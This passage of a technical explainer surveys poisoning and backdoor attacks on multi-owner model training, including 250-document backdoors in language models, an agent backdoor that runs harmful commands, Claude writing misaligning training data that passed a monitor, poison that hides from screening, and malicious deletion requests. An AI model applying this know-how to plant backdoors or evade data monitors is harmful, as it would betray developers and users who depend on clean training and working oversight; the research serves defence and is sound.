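Owners can also use poisoned data to make the model leak other owners' records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple classifier that labels a new case by majority vote among the most similar training records. The attacker adds records that produce a near-tie around one patient's record. If that record is in the training data, it decides the vote, so the classifier's answer reveals whether the patient is there. Adding many copies of the record would not work, because the classifier would then give the same answer whether or not another owner had contributed it.

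Neural networks have no such clear-cut votes, but the attack still works on them. With eight poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, Tramèr and colleagues detected a chosen image 59% of the time when it was present, up from 7% without poison. In both cases they wrongly reported an absent image as present only 0.1% of the time. If one in 100 of the patients hospital B tests is in the data, a positive result at these rates would be right 41% of the time without poison and 86% with it. In another experiment, a language model's training text contained a secret six-digit number. Adding 64 poisoned sentences to the text reduced the median number of guesses needed to recover the number from 9,018 to 230.

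The attacker in these experiments submits poisoned data once, follows the training protocol, and afterwards only queries the finished model. Secure multi-party computation does not stop this attack, because each owner still chooses its own input and the finished model still leaks information about its training data. An attacker that supplied half of the data could cut the error rate of membership inference (inferring whether a record was in the training data) by a factor of eight on everyone else's records. Differential privacy helps, because its guarantee for each record holds even if the rest of the dataset is poisoned, but the added noise usually makes the model less accurate.

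### How much poison a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents are enough to poison a language model. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safe because nobody could supply enough of it. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

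The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, used here as a measure of how disordered the generated text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, the absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

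An owner that supplies 1% of a corpus can hide this dose easily. The figures below assume that its documents are as long on average as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| The owner's 1% | about 71,000 documents | about 1.55 million documents |
| Share of the owner's documents needed for 250 poisoned ones | 1 in 286 | 1 in 6,190 |
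| Chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one | 97% | 15% |

The last row follows from $1-(1-250/N)^{1000}$, where $N$ is the number of documents the owner supplies. For the larger model, the company would have to read about 18,500 of the owner's documents for a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one. It would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy with gibberish but not with a plausible false statement.

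Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. They trained models on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was poisoned, and then trained them further on clean data only. When prompts contained a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the model with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 600 million. For a rare trigger that an attacker has to insert, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

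This attack needed far more poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, a tenth of what an owner of 1% of the data would supply. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, against 20% for a comparable model at the full dose. That result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not try the more effective natural trigger at low doses. The figure of 250 documents is therefore good evidence for simple backdoors, but not a threshold for every kind of harm.

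### What screening misses

The company can screen contributions before it trains on them, for example with another language model that looks for harmful content. To stop a patient attacker, the filter has to catch nearly all the poison. If the owner in the right-hand column poisoned 1% of its 1.55 million documents, the filter would have to catch more than 99.3% of the poisoned documents to leave fewer than 100. A random sample would contain some of them, but a reviewer would have to recognise them as poison. The most effective poison that Hu and colleagues tested was ordinary prose, with no conspicuous format that a filter could look for.

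Training data can do harm without looking harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data for a small research model. The data had to make the small model misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers did not intend, and pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses for its own training data. With enough attempts, Claude produced data that did both.

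The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage in this test by letting it practise against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defences. A hospital would normally have no such access, but a dishonest owner could practise in much the same way if the company reported every rejection and accepted unlimited resubmissions. Limiting resubmissions and keeping the screening rules secret should therefore make evasion harder.

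A company that trains a trial model on each hospital's data may still miss the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that has little effect alone but becomes effective when the trainer adds clean data. In one experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the instruction, for requests with other names or none, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing "Michael" and to none of the others.

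Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing a list always occurs together with the name, so the training gives no indication of which one the German belongs to. The clean lists show the same task without the name and so leave the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the hidden behaviour that the trained model shows is

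$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises $L$ to 0.76. The formula fits the pattern well, but the researchers chose these constants for illustration, and the formula doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without any clean data.

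The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour and with images. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work, all under a particular instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%, while under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Unrelated clean data had a much weaker effect or none.

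This effect requires clean data of the same kind, which the other owners supply in joint training. Hospital B's scans could pass a test on their own and still create a backdoor once the company adds the scans from hospitals A and C. The company would have to test the full mixture and would still need to guess the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of the data, such as a hospital's own template, before mixing. They have not tested this defence, and their evidence for the effect comes mainly from small models and datasets they built themselves.

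### Repairing the model by unlearning

Suppose the company discovers the poison after training and wants to avoid full retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight approximate methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. These are the results for CIFAR-10, as accuracy on new images in percent:

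| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Continue training on the remaining images | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB (imitate the old model on the remaining images only) | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| Continue training the last layers only | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Raise the loss on the poisoned images | 10 | 10 | 10 |
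| Full retraining | 89.24 | 89.24 | 89.24 |

Continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but three of the methods in the table left the model worse than it was after the poisoning. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

The methods were less effective against poison that does not reduce general accuracy. Continued training typically failed against poison that makes the model misclassify particular images. No method removed every type of poison, and success with images did not carry over to language. For example, raising the loss on the poisoned records reduced the effect of some poisons in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, a small language model.

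Pawelczyk and colleagues also added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training records and kept a copy of the noise. The noise does not lower accuracy, but the trained model's gradients remain slightly correlated with it, so a tester can check whether the records still influence the model. Most of the methods appeared to have removed the records when tested with standard membership inference, but the noise test showed that none had removed them completely. If the deletion method is approximate, the model could therefore still contain a working backdoor even when the proof of deletion is valid.

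The researchers offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Removing poison requires a larger change to the model than removing the same number of ordinary records, so a small computing budget may run out too early. The change also lies in a direction that clean records hardly affect. In a linear diagnostic model, let $x_j$ be 1 if a scan has a mark in the corner and 0 otherwise. For a scan with prediction $\hat y$ and correct value $y$, the gradient for the mark's parameter is proportional to

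$$(\hat y-y)\,x_j$$

Training on a scan without the mark does not change the mark's parameter, however wrong the prediction. If the mark were a trigger that only poisoned scans carried, the company could train on clean scans indefinitely without changing the parameter that makes the trigger work. Neural networks do not separate features so neatly, and Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. But in the largest model of Hu and colleagues, the natural trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean post-training and on 92.7% after the last.

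Raising the loss on the poisoned records avoids this problem because it uses those records directly. However, it has no natural stopping point. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, compared 100 models treated this way with 100 retrained ones and found that most settings either changed almost nothing or ruined the model. In one of the better cases, removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining. They explain the failures by the similarity between deleted and retained records. If the forget set $F$ is a random sample, a retrained model should be about as accurate on it as on new data:

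$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}-\text{Acc}_F|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 deleted records, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Forcing the model to fail on these records therefore moves it away from the retrained one. This argument is weaker for poison, because a good model's predictions should differ from false labels. In either case, sensitivity to settings remains a problem, because the company has no retrained model to compare against when deciding when to stop.

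Some results are more favourable, mostly for mislabelled data. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a method based on gradient projection, which tries to avoid disturbing what the model learned from the remaining records, recovered much of the lost accuracy even when up to half of the samples had false labels. *MUBox* (2025) tested a projection method, PGU, on a different network and found that it no longer preserved accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Another method, which pushes many parameters towards zero, did better. Success against backdoors also depended heavily on the attack and its settings. *Position* (2026) describes existing methods as often unable to remove the effects of poison, but it relies on the experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Approximate unlearning can therefore be a reasonable way to restore lost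 accuracy, which the company can measure, but it is a poor way to remove a backdoor whose trigger the company does not know.

Full retraining is more reliable, but restarting from an earlier checkpoint saves little computation. If 250 poisoned documents are at random positions in the training text, the first appears on average after only 0.4% of the run, so the company would have to repeat nearly all of it. Sharding, as in SISA, could help if the company gives each owner a separate shard, although a model trained on one hospital's patients may work less well for patients at other hospitals.

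### When the company finds only part of the poison

Even full retraining fails if the company has not found enough of the poison. The undetected records stay in the training data and plant the trigger again, as *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out. Suppose an owner contributed 1,000 poisoned documents and the company finds 700. The remaining 300 are more than the 250 that were enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, so the new model would still have the backdoor even if the company carried out exact unlearning faultlessly and proved it. To get down to 100, the company would have to find 90% of the poisoned documents.

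Approximate unlearning may have an advantage over retraining, which removes only the influence of the records on the list. A method that weakens the parameters responsible for the trigger may also undo the effect of undiscovered poison. Schoepf and Foster developed such a method for cases where the trainer knows only a subset of the poison. It removed poison better than SSD, the earlier method it builds on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

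If the company knows who contributed the poisoned records, it can also remove all of that owner's data and retrain. This removes poisoned records it has not identified, but it also loses the owner's sound records, and it fails if several owners have worked together. Deletion can also be risky, because an attacker can prepare a backdoor that only a deletion activates.

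## Can contributions be checked without being seen?

Hiding the data protects the hospitals from a dishonest company, but it also keeps the company from noticing a false diagnosis in record 5. Federated learning usually hides each hospital's update with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does not prevent an owner from sending a harmful update.

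### Masks that cancel

Suppose the three hospitals want to send updates of 12, 7 and 20 thousandths for one parameter. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999, called a mask. A and B choose 300, A and C choose 450, and B and C choose 120. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. As with the earlier secret shares, only the last three digits count, so a hospital with a negative result adds 1,000 to it.

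| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 300 + 450 | 762 |
| B | 7 | − 300 + 120 | 827 |
| C | 20 | − 450 − 120 | 450 |

The company adds the three numbers and gets 2,039. Dropping the thousands leaves 39, which is the sum of the true updates because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The company now knows that the average update is 13, but it hasn't learned any individual update.

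If hospital C loses its connection before sending, its masks no longer cancel, and the company gets 589 instead of 19. Practical protocols have the owners exchange shares of their secrets beforehand, so that those still online can help remove the leftover masks. The sum also gives less protection in a small group. Hospitals A and C could together subtract their own updates from 39 and find that hospital B's update was 7.

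### How the company can isolate one update

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that the company can get around the masks without breaking them. The company sends out the model from which each hospital calculates its update, so it can send hospital B the normal model and A and C altered versions that produce a gradient of zero on any data. The sum is then 0 + 7 + 0, which is hospital B's update. Adding more owners would not help, because the company can send altered models to all but one of them. From that one owner's update, it can use known methods to reconstruct approximate copies of the training records.

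A less conspicuous variant alters the model so that only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions, have zero gradients at the other hospitals. From those parameters, the company can tell whether hospital B's minibatch contains something it is looking for, such as a particular patient. In another attack, by Fowl and colleagues, the server adds a layer to the network that preserves information about individual inputs. Pasquini and colleagues consider this attack less practical because the server has to change the network's design and know something about the owners' data.

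Owners can detect that they were sent different models by comparing what they received. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), several intermediate servers each send the owners an authentication code, and an owner that receives differing codes stops participating. The three hospitals could also compare hashes of their models. Comparing would not expose a harmful model that the company sends to everyone. The hospitals could rule that out by calculating each new model themselves from the published sum, although the original design of federated learning leaves this to the server because it scales better.

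A company could also lie about who takes part. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) makes the server commit to the owners' public keys and uses signed messages as evidence of whose updates the server included. The protocol assumes that the initial registration is honest. If the company could register invented hospitals, it would know their updates and could subtract them from the sum.

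### Proving that a hidden update is not too large

An owner can keep its update secret and still prove in zero knowledge that it obeys a rule. The most common rule limits the update's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, use the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, while a negative number never is. To show that its update $\mathbf{x}$ is no longer than $L$, the owner finds whole numbers $a_1$ to $a_4$ such that

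$$L^2=\|\mathbf{x}\|^2+a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2+a_4^2$$

Suppose the limit is 15 and hospital B's update is (12, 5). The squares of 12 and 5 add up to 169, which is 56 below the limit of 15² = 225, and 56 = 6² + 4² + 2² + 0². Hospital B commits to all six numbers and proves the equation without revealing any of them. With an update of (12, 10), the remainder would be −19, and squares can't add up to a negative number. Because the calculation drops multiples of a large prime, very large numbers could make a false equation appear true, so hospital B must also prove that its numbers are small enough.

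A limit on the length of each update stops an owner from overwhelming the others in a single round. Suppose the model has one parameter for ordinary signs of disease and another for a mark in the corner of the scan, and hospital B needs to raise the second by 80 to make a backdoor work. Hospitals A and C send (6, 0) and (5, 0). Since the company averages the three updates, hospital B could reach its goal in one round by sending (6, 240), but a length limit of 10 would block that update.

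Hospital B can instead send (6, 8), whose length is exactly 10. This raises the second parameter by 2.67, so it reaches 80 after 30 rounds. The other hospitals' updates do not reverse the increase, because their scans do not have the mark. A limit of 7 would delay the backdoor to 67 rounds, but it would also start to exclude honest hospitals with large updates. The limit is much more useful with many participants. If hospital B were one of 1,000 owners, the same attack would take 10,000 rounds.

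### What the checks cost

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, an owner using a single thread of an Apple M4 processor took about one second to generate all its proofs for an update with roughly 1,000 entries, and 15 seconds for one with 16,000. The proofs also cover a second limit, on the size of each entry. The owner sent 166 KB for the smaller update and 660 KB for the larger one. An earlier system, *RoFL* (2021), required each owner to send 75 MB for 262,000 parameters, 72 times as much as the update alone. Ma and colleagues designed their system for small models and exclude large language models from its scope.

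Checking only a random sample of the entries takes less work. *RoFL* assumes that an attack needs at least 0.5% of the entries to exceed the limit, and accepts a one in 100 million chance of missing it. Checking about 3,700 entries is enough, since $0.995^{3{,}700}$ is just under $10^{-8}$. An attack that works with fewer oversized entries would be more likely to pass.

Systems also differ in what happens when a proof fails. According to Ma and colleagues, RoFL and one version of ACORN (Bell and colleagues) have to abandon the whole round, so a dishonest hospital could block training by repeatedly sending invalid proofs. EIFFeL (Chowdhury and colleagues) can continue without the offender, but each owner's work grows with the square of the number of owners, which is hardly a problem for three hospitals but too much for thousands of phones.

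The more robust version of ACORN also removes offenders, but it typically needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for each sum when there are 500 to 2,000 owners. Armadillo needs three. The number of rounds matters because some owners drop out in each one. If 1% leave per round, a 20-round protocol loses about a fifth of its owners and may fail.

Adding these checks weakens what researchers can prove about privacy. Ma and colleagues prove that Armadillo hides individual updates from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, even if it colludes with a limited share of the owners. They have no such proof for a server that breaks the protocol, and say that RoFL and ACORN have none either once they include input checks. The usual proof technique has to change a value after the owner has sent its message, but the input check has already committed the owner to that value. The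 lack of a proof does not mean that an attack exists, or that no protocol can combine input checks with provable privacy against such a server.

### Ignoring unusual updates

The company could also combine updates in a way that gives outliers little influence. It could take the median update for each parameter, or use Krum, which selects an update close to many others. With the median, hospital B's slow attack fails because the three updates for the mark's parameter are 0, 8 and 0, so the median is 0 in every round.

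The median can also discard an update from an honest hospital with unusual patients. If one parameter matters only for the rare disease in hospital C's record 7, the updates might be 0, 0 and 9, and the median is again 0. The model then never learns to recognise the disease, although this may be the main reason for including hospital C. The rule cannot distinguish a rare disease from a trigger by the numbers alone.

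Such rules are also hard to apply to hidden updates, because sorting and comparing values takes a lot of computation in cryptographic protocols. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) therefore let the company see the updates and make it prove to everyone else that it applied the rule correctly. Each hospital scales its update to a fixed length before submitting it. The company checks the length, adds up the scaled updates and measures how closely the direction of each one matches that of the sum. It then excludes every update whose similarity is below a threshold, either a fixed value or the average similarity.

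Suppose three honest hospitals, A, B and C, have scaled updates of (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). The updates add up to (1.96, 1.28), and their cosine similarities to this sum are 0.84, 0.96 and 0.55. The company excludes hospital C because its similarity is below the average of 0.78. An optional weighting would also give hospital B nearly four times as much influence as A, because B's update is closer to the sum. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that always splitting the owners into two groups could exclude up to half of the honest ones, and they add an optional test of whether a split is needed.

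Each hospital publishes a signed commitment to its update, and the company's proof must cover all of them, so the company cannot leave out hospital C's update or replace it unnoticed. The proof does not reveal which hospitals the rule excluded, or how many, so that attackers cannot adjust their updates until they just pass. But an honest hospital whose updates are excluded never finds out either. In the experiments, the method lost less than 4% accuracy on average under several poisoning attacks, and generating and checking the proofs took minutes.

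The method assumes that at most half of the owners are malicious. Attackers can also design small changes that stay close to the honest updates, and several published attacks do this to get past outlier rules.

### One model per owner

Secure multi-party computation normally produces a single model, so one poisoned dataset can affect every prediction. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) found that one malicious owner out of 20 could plant a backdoor that worked every time. They instead have each owner train its own model and divide it into secret shares for the servers. The models then vote on each prediction, and the servers learn neither the models nor the individual votes.

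This limits each malicious owner to one vote. Suppose there are $m$ owners, $t$ of them malicious, and an honest owner's model is wrong with probability at most $p$. On average, at least $(m-t)(1-p)$ models vote correctly. For this to be a majority,

$$(m-t)(1-p)>\frac{m}{2}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad t<\frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}$$

With 20 owners, the vote can tolerate eight malicious owners at an error rate of 10%, but only five at 30%. The calculation assumes that honest models make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if some scans are difficult for every hospital.

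The votes also provide a certificate for each prediction that does not depend on this assumption. If the leading answer has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$, changing the models of up to

$$\left\lceil\frac{c_1-c_2}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

owners cannot change the result. A vote of 14 to 6 withstands three malicious owners. With only three hospitals, a unanimous vote withstands one and a vote of 2 to 1 withstands none. The certificate guarantees that a few owners could not have changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

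In a test with images of the digits 1 and 7, the backdoor never worked with up to 9 malicious owners out of 20, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 99%. Results were weaker on harder tasks. On photographs of clothing, an attack on images that were already hard to classify succeeded 32% of the time with one malicious owner out of ten. For CIFAR-10, the owners started from a model already trained on other images. The vote classified 62.8% of images correctly, compared with 65% for a single model trained on all the data, but only 39.8% of predictions were both correct and certain to withstand two malicious owners out of ten.

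Training takes less work because most of it happens outside the secure computation. For one network, Chaudhari and colleagues cut training time by a factor of 39 and communication by a factor of 36. Predictions take longer, 26 milliseconds compared with 3.5, because the servers must run every owner's model. Most of this difference disappears when the owners share a pre-trained model and adjust only its last layer.

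Hospital C is again at a disadvantage. Before the vote, the servers test each model on validation data contributed by all owners and exclude any model with low accuracy. This removes crudely poisoned models, but it can also remove an honest model trained on unusual patients. Even if hospital C's model passes, the other two can outvote it on every case of the rare disease. The vote also becomes less accurate the more the owners' data differ. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that owners in this situation check the accuracy early, which takes little time, and switch to ordinary secure training if it is too low, although they would then lose the protection against poison.

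### Finding the owner responsible for a wrong prediction

Some poisoned data will pass all these checks and be discovered only when a doctor notices a strange diagnosis. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding out which owner's data caused the error without opening anyone's records. The method uses the gradients described earlier. If training on a record moves the parameters in the same direction as teaching the model the wrong diagnosis would, that record may have helped cause the error.

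During training, the servers save the model at several points, along with compressed gradients for every record, all as secret shares. After an error, they calculate a score for each record $z$:

$$I(z)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\cos\!\Big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(w^{(t)},z),\;\nabla\mathcal{L}(w^{(t)},\hat z)\Big)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the misdiagnosed scan with the wrong answer, $w^{(t)}$ is the model saved at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. An owner's score is the average score of its $k$ highest-scoring records, because averaging over all records would hide a few poisoned ones. If 5 of an owner's 5,000 records score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the average over all records is 0.0009, while the average of the top 32 is 0.14. The servers reveal only the ranking of the owners or a list of suspects.

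An older method, Camel, approximately unlearns one owner's data at a time and checks whether the error disappears. This can fail when two owners supply the same poison, because removing one set leaves the other in place. A record's gradient score does not depend on how many copies there are. Rose and colleagues compared the two approaches with ten owners and set each threshold to accuse an innocent owner in about 0.1% of ordinary errors. These are the percentages of malicious owners they identified on CIFAR-10:

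| Attack | UTrace, 1 malicious owner | UTrace, 4 malicious owners | Unlearning, 1 malicious owner | Unlearning, 4 malicious owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| False labels for one group of images | 72.2 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 1.6 |
| Subtly altered images, correct labels, one target (Witches' Brew) | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| Subtly altered images, correct labels, backdoor (Sleeper Agent) | 35.3 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
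| Backdoor designed to evade unlearning | 99.8 | 90.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

UTrace is therefore reliable against conspicuous backdoors but misses most owners who cooperate on correctly labelled poison. The unlearning method does better against one such attack, Sleeper Agent, but fails against attackers who know how it works. In the first row, the unlearning method wrongly accused 2.5% of innocent owners with one malicious owner present, compared with 0.02% for UTrace. The ranking is more informative than the list of suspects. For Witches' Brew, the owner with the highest score was malicious in every test, even when the score was too low for an accusation.

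Preparing the gradients for CIFAR-10 in the secure computation took 374 hours when the servers were assumed to follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours (57 days) when the protocol also had to withstand a malicious server. The unlearning method took 696 and 2,734 hours, respectively. Once the gradients were prepared, tracing one error with UTrace took less than four minutes on a fast local network, but more than six hours with protection against a malicious server over a simulated long-distance connection.

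Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports an error is honest. A malicious user could report made-up errors to incriminate a particular hospital. They suggest using cryptographic commitments to prevent this.

### Receipts for later audits

A malicious owner could also sabotage an investigation by submitting clean data in place of the data it contributed. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system that prevents this with a cryptographic receipt. After training, the receipt contains signatures and commitments to each owner's data and to the model. When a doctor queries the model, Arc adds two more commitments, one to the scan and one to the diagnosis. If the doctor later requests an audit, the owners submit their data again as secret shares, and the servers check this data against the receipt before investigating.

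The servers make this check fast by treating the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluating it at a random point. If hospital B's data were just 66 and 3, the polynomial would be $66\beta+3\beta^2$, which gives 960 at $\beta=10$. If the hospital later submitted 67 and 3, the result would be 970. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a point chosen at random from an enormous range almost certainly exposes the change. A random mask keeps the result from revealing anything about the data.

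The receipt is 496 bytes after training and 720 bytes for a prediction, however large the model is. Fine-tuning BERT, a language model with 85 million parameters, took 5.4 days in secure computation among servers that follow the protocol, and the checks added 11 minutes. With ordinary hashes, the checks would have added 1.1 days. Checking a prediction takes between a few seconds and a few minutes, at least ten times as long as making the prediction.

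Both kinds of investigation conflict with deletion. An audit with Arc requires the original data, so if hospital B had erased record 5 at a patient's request, its data would no longer match the receipt and hospital B would be identified as the party at fault. To prevent this, the company and the hospitals would need to issue new receipts after every deletion. UTrace avoids this problem by storing compressed gradients, so the hospitals can erase their records after training. But the stored gradient of record 5 is derived from the patient's data, so the deletion is incomplete unless the servers erase the gradient too. A malicious owner could then use a deletion request to destroy the evidence.

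## What if an owner asks to delete data it never contributed?

A malicious owner can also damage the model directly by asking the company to delete data that the owner never contributed. Most unlearning methods assume that the forget set is part of the training set. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) systematically studied what happens when a request violates this assumption, and whether a trainer can notice.

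### Why retraining is safe and other methods are not

Suppose hospital B asks to delete a ninth record that it never sent. If the company unlearns by retraining, it finds no such record to remove and trains on the same eight records as before. The only harm is wasted computing time, which the company can avoid by checking for the record before it retrains. Subtracting stored updates is just as safe, because the company has no stored update for a ninth record.

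The danger comes from methods that use the file in the request to calculate how to change the model. The best known is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set $F$:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{\eta}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\nabla\mathcal{L}\big(w,(x,y)\big)$$

This formula does not depend on whether the model was trained on $F$, so the method pushes the model away from any records it receives. Suppose the model's parameter for ordinary signs of disease is 2.0, and the company deletes a record by calculating its contribution from the file and subtracting it. The genuine record 5 contributed 0.3, so an honest request leaves 1.7. If hospital B sends an altered version with a calculated contribution of 2.5, the parameter becomes −0.5, and the model treats signs of disease as signs of health.

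Huang and colleagues prove that small alterations can be enough. They consider a simple linear model that adds up all training records, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. To delete a record, the trainer subtracts it again. For genuine records this gives precisely the retrained model, so the method is not at fault for being approximate. But suppose there are $n$ records of length 1, and an attacker requests the deletion of $m$ of them after shifting each by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts most. A retained record that used to have a score of about 1 for the correct answer then has a score of roughly

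$$1-\frac{m\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A negative score means a wrong answer. With 100 records and a shift of half a record's length, 21 altered records are enough to make the model misclassify every retained record. The proof requires the number of features per record to be far larger than the number of records. It doesn't extend to neural networks, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

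### Ten to a hundred altered images

Huang and colleagues tested image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with requests to delete 10 to 100 images. The attacker starts with genuine training images, simulates their deletion and measures the damage to the model. It then changes the pixels slightly to increase the damage, and repeats this many times. The altered images look almost the same as the originals.

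With full access to the model, the attack reduced accuracy on new images to 3.6% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for ImageNet in the worst cases. After honest requests of the same sizes, the CIFAR-10 model classified 87% to 88% of new images correctly. The researchers used plain gradient ascent and two variants designed to also protect the remaining data. One variant continues training on the retained images, and the other keeps the model's predictions for them close to the old ones. Neither variant helped much. For every request size, accuracy on the retained images fell by at least 89 percentage points in the worst case. An attacker that prepared its request for the wrong one of the three methods did about as much damage.

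The paper also reports accuracies of 8.5% and 1.3% for attackers that can only query the model. Its detailed results roughly support the ImageNet figure. For CIFAR-10, however, they show a loss of at most 38 points on new images, which would leave about half of them correctly classified. These are the average losses on retained images under plain gradient ascent, in percentage points:

| Images in the request | Full access, CIFAR-10 | Full access, ImageNet | Queries only, CIFAR-10 | Queries only, ImageNet | Prepared on another model, CIFAR-10 |
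|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 69.0 | 48.4 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 27.0 | 59.5 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 15.6 | 55.8 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 11.9 | 26.4 | 3.6 |

Limiting the size of deletion requests would not protect the company, because attackers with less access did more damage when they submitted fewer images. Gradient ascent averages over the images in a request, so ten images can move the model as far as a hundred can. A smaller request also gives the attacker fewer pixels to optimise.

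"Queries only" still assumes strong access, because the attacker has to learn the loss after each trial deletion, and a search of 1,000 steps needs at least 2,000 such measurements. A company that carries out deletions once a month would not provide them. The last column is more realistic for an outsider, who trains a similar model, prepares the request on that model and sends it to the company. A request with ten images still makes the company's model lose almost half of its accuracy.

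### Removing more than the owner's own data

An attack published a year earlier needs only the predictions that any user of the model can see. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a cloud service that runs a model for its developer and handles deletion requests. The service has test data but no training data, partly for privacy reasons, so owners have to upload the data they want deleted. An owner with a genuine right to deletion can then alter its records so that the service removes more than that owner's information. The researchers call this over-unlearning.

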